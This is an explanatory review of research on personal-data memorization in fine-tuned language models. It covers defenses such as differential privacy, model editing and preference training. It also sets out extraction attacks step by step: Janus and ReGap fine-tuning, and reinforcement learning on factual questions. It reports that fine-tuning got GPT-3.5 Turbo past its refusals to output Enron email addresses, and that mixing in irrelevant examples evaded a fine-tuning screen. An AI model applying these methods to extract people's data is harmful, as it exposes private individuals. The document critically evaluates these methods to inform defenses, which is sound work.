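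Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, attacked scrubbed models. They generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 more. Each of these 100 contained an invented drug name and was repeated between one and 64 times. After fine-tuning, they gave the model a record up to the drug name and compared the probability it assigned to the true name with those it assigned to 6,300 other invented names. A model that had not trained on the record would have almost no chance of ranking the true name first.

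| Training data or method | Qwen3.5-4B, true name ranked first | gpt-oss-20b, true name ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 86% | 73% |
| Scrubbed records | 87% | 68% |
| Records rewritten by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| The same, with an instruction to replace distinctive details | 5% | 1% |
| Original records, trained with DP (ε = 8) | 0% | 0% |

Scrubbing made almost no difference here. This is consistent with the 2023 result, because the scrubber looked for names, addresses and similar identifiers, not drug names. But a rare drug can single out a patient, so the experiment measures the gap in protection for details outside a tagger's categories.

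Rewriting addresses that gap by having a second language model write a new version of each record, with instructions to replace anything rare enough to identify the patient with something plausible. This worked much better with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 than with a small open model. When the small model did the rewriting, the true name ranked first for 24% of records on Qwen3.5-4B. Rewriting gives no formal guarantee, and even with GPT-5.5 a few drug names came through. It can also change medical facts, as when a history of bypass surgery became a history of a different heart procedure. A hospital that used an outside company's model would also have to send that company the original records.

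### Later evidence on differential privacy

DP did best in that comparison, although it reduced predictive performance more than most of the alternatives did. Under DP, the probability of producing a planted drug name stayed below one in 100 billion, even for records repeated 64 times. The formal guarantee is worthless for 64 copies, since it allows them to raise that probability by a factor of e^512. In practice the noise and the cap on each record's influence were enough, at least in two rounds of training on a few thousand records. Because nobody could guess these names, only memorization could have leaked them, and DP left practically none. This fits the suspicion that some of the 3% in 2023 was not memorization.

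In a closer repetition of the 2023 experiment, DP gave less protection. Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025), in *PATCH*, also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the ECHR cases with DP at ε = 8. Extraction recall fell only from 10.9% to 5.4%, and precision stayed at about 40%. DP hardly reduced recall on GPT-2 Medium, but it cut recall from 2.9% to 0.5% on Meta's newer Llama-3.2-1B.

The two experiments differ in their training software and in what they count. Hughes and colleagues averaged the results for names, locations and national or ethnic groups, and a model can write "Berlin" or "Turkish" without having seen any particular record. But they excluded whatever the public model produced in a large sample, so such words may not explain the whole difference in results. Either way, ε = 8 alone does not predict how much a given model will leak.

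Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied PII that appears only in a model's input. They fine-tuned Llama models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 discharge summaries of a Munich hospital. The summaries contained names that the plans did not need. In their strongest attack, they prompted a model with the 50 tokens before a name plus the name's first letter. They compared DP with methods applied after fine-tuning, including preference training (DPO), which teaches the model to prefer text with masked names over the original.

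| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, no defence | With DP | With preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, average of several runs | 25 | 45.6 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one run | 83 | 48 | 50 | 3 |

The table gives the number of correct names. Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods reduce direct memorization in the 1B model by only about 40%, and that DP stops working well at 8B. But the untouched models in the first column had never seen these private records, so their correct answers must be guesses or names copied from the prompt. In the 1B model, fine-tuning added about 21 correct names to the original 25, and DP removed all but two of the added names. Results without a defence varied widely between runs, so the exact share removed is uncertain, but it looks much higher than 40%.

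At 8B, fine-tuning reduced the number of correct names, so DP had no visible increase to remove. Preference training did far better at that size because it discourages the model from writing any names, whether memorised or guessed. That may be the better protection for a patient whose name would otherwise appear. It lowered quality slightly more than DP did. Its outputs scored 0.70 for similarity to the real follow-up plans, compared with 0.72 under DP and 0.74 without a defence.

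### Editing the model

PATCH, the method Hughes and colleagues propose, changes the finished model directly. It has four steps.

1. The team collects passages containing PII and makes a second version of each with a different name, place or nationality.
2. An attribution method compares the model's behaviour on the two versions and scores each internal connection by how much it contributes to predicting the right PII.
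3. The team keeps the top 1% or 5% of connections for each type of PII and selects those that all three types share.
4. It sets the selected connections to zero or to their average value.

On GPT-2 Large, this lowered extraction recall from about 11% to 1.8% and raised perplexity by less than one point, a better result than DP achieved in the same experiments. The paper's abstract gives the largest reduction in recall as 65%, but the results section reports 80–86%, which is consistent with the GPT-2 Large figures.

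Combining PATCH with DP reduced recall on GPT-2 Large further, to about 1%, but raised precision to about 80%. An attacker would therefore recover very little personal information, but most of it would be correct. The combination also weakens the formal guarantee, because finding the connections uses the private data again, and ε does not cover that additional use.

Hughes and colleagues attacked the edited models only with empty prompts, so the effect of the editing on reconstruction and inference is unknown. PATCH and preference training both act on a model that has already learned from the PII. They may suppress the PII in the output without erasing it from the model, and further training could then bring it back.

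## Recovering forgotten personal information by further training

Personal information can disappear from a model's answers without anyone trying to suppress it. Training on new material can undo earlier adjustments to the model, and its performance on the old material may collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is one reason a model may fail to give an email address that was in its pretraining data.

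In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue that personal details a model seems to have forgotten are often still recoverable. Their attack, Janus, fine-tunes the model on a few other people's details. Suppose a model was trained on Marta Lindqvist's email address but no longer gives it when asked. According to Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning the model on the names and email addresses of ten other people from the same data may bring hers back. The attacker needs those ten real pairs and a way to fine-tune the model. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service.

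The targeted form of the attack has three steps.

1. The attacker writes each known pair as a plain sentence, such as "the email address of Ivo Keller is" followed by the address. If Keller has two addresses, both go into one entry, so that the same name never leads to conflicting answers.
2. The attacker fine-tunes the model on these sentences, usually for only two or three passes, since a longer run would mostly teach it the ten known pairs by heart.
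3. The attacker enters the same sentence with Lindqvist's name and takes the first address in the output.

In the untargeted form, the attacker has no names and uses random strings instead. The fine-tuned model still often outputs a real person's details. With 10,000 such queries to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Chen and colleagues recovered 1.22% of the names in their Enron training data, compared with 0.08% from empty prompts to the model before fine-tuning. Precision, the share of generated names that were real, hardly changed (16.5% against 15.5%), so the gain came mostly from the model writing more names.

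The case for Janus rests on three premises:

- The associations survive later training, even when the model no longer answers with them.
- Fine-tuning on a few real pairs revives the others.
- What comes back is memory, and not a naming pattern that the model picked up from those few pairs.

### What survives later training

Chen and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 on name and address pairs from the Enron corpus, then on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so that they would know exactly what the model had learned and forgotten. They then ran Janus with a small sample of the original pairs.

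They compared the stages using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models represent the same inputs. GPT-2 processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns an input into a long list of numbers. CKA takes a layer from each model and checks whether the same inputs end up close together or far apart in both. A value of 1 means both layers arrange the inputs in the same way, and 0 means the arrangements have nothing in common.

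For pairs left out of the Janus fine-tuning, most layers still looked much as they had before the WikiText training. That training had changed the last layer most, and Janus largely restored it, even when fine-tuning used only 0.1% of the original pairs.

This is only weak evidence that the memories survived. CKA compares many inputs at once, so it can be high because both models process sentences about email addresses in a similar way, whether or not either still links each name to the right address. The comparison also leaves out a useful baseline, the original GPT-2 before it trained on the pairs. Recovery may also be easier in the staged version than after real pretraining, because the model learned the pairs as its only task and forgot them soon afterwards.

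### How many pairs it takes

Fine-tuning on very few pairs can recover addresses. On GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning on a single real pair recovered 15.5% of the Enron addresses, ten pairs recovered 30.6%, and thirty recovered 32.1%. Putting up to 20 pairs in the prompt without fine-tuning recovered at most 18.1%.

We would expect such a fast rise if the pairs reactivate something the model already holds, but also if they merely show it that an Enron address is a first name, a dot, a surname and "@enron.com", since one example is nearly enough to teach that format.

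Chen and colleagues report that the attack works best with pairs from the model's own training data. Training on these pairs brought the layers closer to their earlier state than training on pairs the model had never seen, and random strings did worst. But this comparison uses only CKA, and the paper does not report how many addresses were recovered with each kind of pair, so an attacker with unseen pairs might do almost as well or much worse.

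### Memory or naming pattern

The results for GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on 30 real pairs, depend heavily on how easy the answer is to guess.

| What the attacker wants | Pairs in the test set | Before Janus | After Janus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address, all of Enron | 10,097 | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| Email address, outside enron.com | 3,283 | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Country or other place, ECHR cases | 4,518 | 0.22% | 6.16% |
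| Social security number, from a username | 1,618 | 0.06% | 2.08% |

Together, the first two rows imply that Janus got about half of the enron.com addresses right. Huang and colleagues had excluded these addresses as too predictable. Excluding them here lowers the success rate by nearly nine-tenths.

The fine-tuning pairs strongly steer the model's answers. In another of the team's experiments, all the pairs had yahoo.com addresses, and nearly 90% of the addresses the model then produced were at yahoo.com, although most addresses in the training data were at enron.com. Some of the 3.71% could therefore be lucky guesses that combined a name with a popular email provider. The 6.16% for places is even weaker evidence of memory, because a model that always answered with a country common in the court's cases might do as well.

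The paper's best evidence for Janus is the social security numbers. The model produced about 33 correct numbers after fine-tuning, compared with one before. A username gives no hint of a nine-digit number, so guessing cannot explain this unless a few numbers recur throughout that dataset. Janus therefore seems to recover some real associations, but at a rate closer to 2% than to 35%.

Testing the attack on people absent from the model's training data, as a control, would have helped to separate the two. Like Lukas and colleagues, the team had kept half of each dataset out of training, but it reports no attack on the people who appear only in that half.

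### The result on GPT-3.5 Turbo

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron dataset, then asked it for the addresses of 1,000 other people. It got 69.9% of them right, and 65.8% when fine-tuned on 100 pairs. Without fine-tuning, prompts designed to get around the model's refusals recovered no addresses, even when they included five real pairs as examples.

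The jump from zero to 69.9% may not all be recovered memory, because the ten Enron pairs used for fine-tuning also show the model the enron.com domain and the usual address format. Before fine-tuning, most of the addresses it gave were at other domains. The paper does not split the 69.9% by domain or by how closely the address follows the name, and it does not test the model on people absent from the training data. Such a test would have been hard to design because OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, and the team relied on earlier research suggesting that it included the Enron corpus.

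The result shows that a cheap, publicly available service could make a model that normally declines such requests answer every one, mostly correctly, though it does not establish that the model had stored those addresses.

A second test by the same team supports the same conclusion. The New York Times described it in an article that the Oman Observer reprinted as *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024). After the researchers supplied a short list of the newspaper's employees and their email addresses, GPT-3.5 Turbo returned addresses for more than 30 employees. In the sample output, 80% of the work addresses were correct, while many of the personal ones were slightly or completely wrong. Guessing would produce this difference, because work addresses follow a company format. Work addresses may also be more common in public text, so memorization could have contributed.

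After fine-tuning on 100 Enron pairs, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 got 0% of the addresses right. Chen and colleagues suggest that Meta had probably removed the Enron corpus from its training data. If so, the result counts against pure pattern learning, because a model that had learned the format from 100 examples should guess many addresses whether or not it had seen the corpus. But zero is so low that the fine-tuning may have failed to teach the format. On WikiText, which the team believed both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had trained on, Janus found where a person lives in 4.8% of cases for Llama 2 and up to 14.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with less than 1% without fine-tuning. A name can hint at a place, so these gains could also reflect better guessing rather than recall.

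### Fine-tuning without real pairs

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, ran the control that Janus lacked. They also dropped the requirement that the attacker already hold real pairs. Their attack, ReGap, has the model write its own training examples:

1. The model writes six possible addresses for each name on a list, and the attacker discards those that do not look like email addresses.
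2. The same model computes how probable it finds each remaining answer, and the attacker keeps the 50 most probable.
3. The attacker fine-tunes the model on these 50, right or wrong, by training a small set of added parameters called an adapter.

The team trained six models with 0.1 to 4 billion parameters on 3,000 Enron pairs and then on WikiText. ReGap then raised the number of correct addresses among 100 targets by 6 to 21. The table shows the largest gain, which was on GPT-2 Medium, and several controls.

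| Test | Before | After ReGap | After fine-tuning on real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| The same, with unrelated names in the fine-tuning data | 42% | 57% | – |
| The same adapter on a model that never trained on the targets | 13% | 13% | – |
| Addresses outside enron.com | 46% | 47% | 81% |
| Random addresses | 1% | 2% | – |

The model that had never trained on the targets got 13 of the 100 addresses right, presumably by guessing, and the adapter did not improve on that. The other model's gain therefore depends on its earlier training on the targets. Most of that gain remained when the fine-tuning data contained unrelated names and none of the target addresses, so it does not come from copying answers out of that data.

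The control is not quite complete, because Li and colleagues trained the adapter on one model and transferred it to the other. An adapter fitted to one model's parameters may work less well on another's. Running the whole attack from scratch on the second model would have been a fairer test.

The amount of information recovered may also be small. Li and colleagues derived each name from the email address, so "marta.lindqvist" became "Marta Lindqvist". Given the name, the model had to recall little more than the domain and the punctuation.

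The last two rows, which come from an earlier version of the attack, test what happens when the name is less helpful for predicting the address. For the random addresses, the team paired invented names with meaningless 12-character strings. The model originally learned 95% of these. After training on WikiText it produced 1%, and ReGap recovered almost nothing. ReGap seems to need a regular link between name and address.

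Real pairs did much better on addresses outside enron.com, raising the success rate from 46% to 81%. Outside domains are hard to infer from a name, so this is good evidence for Janus's central claim, at least in a small model that had recently learned the addresses and forgotten only part of them. Li and colleagues do not report testing real pairs on the random addresses, which would be the most direct test of that claim.

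### Training on unrelated facts

In both attacks the fine-tuning data consist of names and addresses, so the data can teach the model a format. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, avoided this by training three models on 1,052 short factual questions with answers from Wikipedia and no email addresses. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An answer earned the full reward if it contained the correct fact.

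Before and after this training, they asked the model for the enron.com addresses of 200 people, using five wordings and ten sampled answers for each. They had first removed every address that followed one of six common patterns for building an address from a name. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to list Enron addresses.

| Model | Parameters | Targets recovered, before | Targets recovered, after | Real addresses listed, before | Real addresses listed, after |
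|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 5.0% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 15.5% | 37.0% | 50 | 83 |

For DeepSeek-V3.1, that is a rise from 31 people to 74. Its refusal rate stayed at 8.78%, so fewer refusals do not explain the increase. The increase is probably somewhat inflated, because the figures come from the point in training when recovery was highest.

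To check whether the models were making up addresses, Zhang and Mireshghallah also asked for the addresses of 100 fictional employees. None of these decoy addresses occurs in the corpus, and the models never produced one. Zhang and Mireshghallah take this as evidence that the gain reflects real recall.

The decoys do not show whether the model guessed real addresses from naming rules. Each decoy combines a fragment of the name with a two-digit number, such as "mar47", so a model that guessed by naming rules would never produce one, however many real addresses it guessed correctly. The absence of decoy matches rules out only a model that somehow matches arbitrary strings, which was never a likely explanation. Better decoys would have the same mix of forms as the real targets. Those targets may still include guessable addresses, since the pattern of an initial, a dot and a surname does not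 seem to be among the six removed.

Two other features of the study do more to answer the objection to Janus. Removing the six patterns excludes most of the addresses a naming rule would get right, and the training data contained no addresses from which the model could have learned a format. Much of the increase is therefore probably memory. The objection still applies to the 69.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because that figure includes every address a rule could predict.

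The lists are harder to interpret. About 82% of the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed were real, both before and after training. A prompt without a name has no cue overlap with any particular address, but the model could have built many of them by combining Enron's address format with employees' names learned from news reports.

The training data were also closer to personal information than the paper's title suggests. Zhang and Mireshghallah describe the data as free of PII, but their sample question asks for a named person's birthday. Practice in recalling facts about people may partly explain why the addresses became easier to extract. Training on chemistry questions alone would test this.

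### Defenses for fine-tuning services

Chen and colleagues propose that providers screen fine-tuning data for attempts to extract PII, and retrain the model to refuse such requests after each customer's fine-tuning. They consider the second option expensive because it needs a lot of human labelling. They also note that other researchers had already evaded an early screening system for GPT-4 by mixing suspicious examples with many irrelevant ones.

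A filter that looks for names next to email addresses should catch a simple Janus file, and also a ReGap file, since invented addresses look like real ones. It would let a set of factual questions through. To detect that attack, a provider would have to test the finished model, ideally by comparing how much PII it leaks before and after fine-tuning. Tests of general ability and refusals would probably miss the change, as both stayed fairly stable in the reinforcement learning study.

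Before releasing a model, developers can also use unlearning, which trains it specifically against giving certain answers. When Li and colleagues tried this, ReGap gained almost nothing. It raised recovery from 71.0% to 71.3% after mild unlearning, and recovery stayed at 32% after a stronger version. They tested only one method on one small model, and even the stronger version left about a third of the addresses available to anyone who asked.

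OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, and blocks a model that fails too often. Two of the categories cover "sensitive" and "highly sensitive" data that violates the company's policies, but the guide does not specify whether a work email address counts. OpenAI apparently screens training files too, since a customer complains in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on its forum, that the company rejected files as unsafe without a clear explanation. A training file must contain at least ten examples, which is as many as Janus needed.

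OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organizations new to fine-tuning have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and remaining customers cannot create new jobs after 6 January 2027. The company scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026, so outsiders can probably no longer repeat the best-known Janus experiment.

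A 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks on both the training data and the finished model. The checks cover violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, but not personal data. Anyone with sufficient hardware can fine-tune open models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 without a provider, so no such checks apply.
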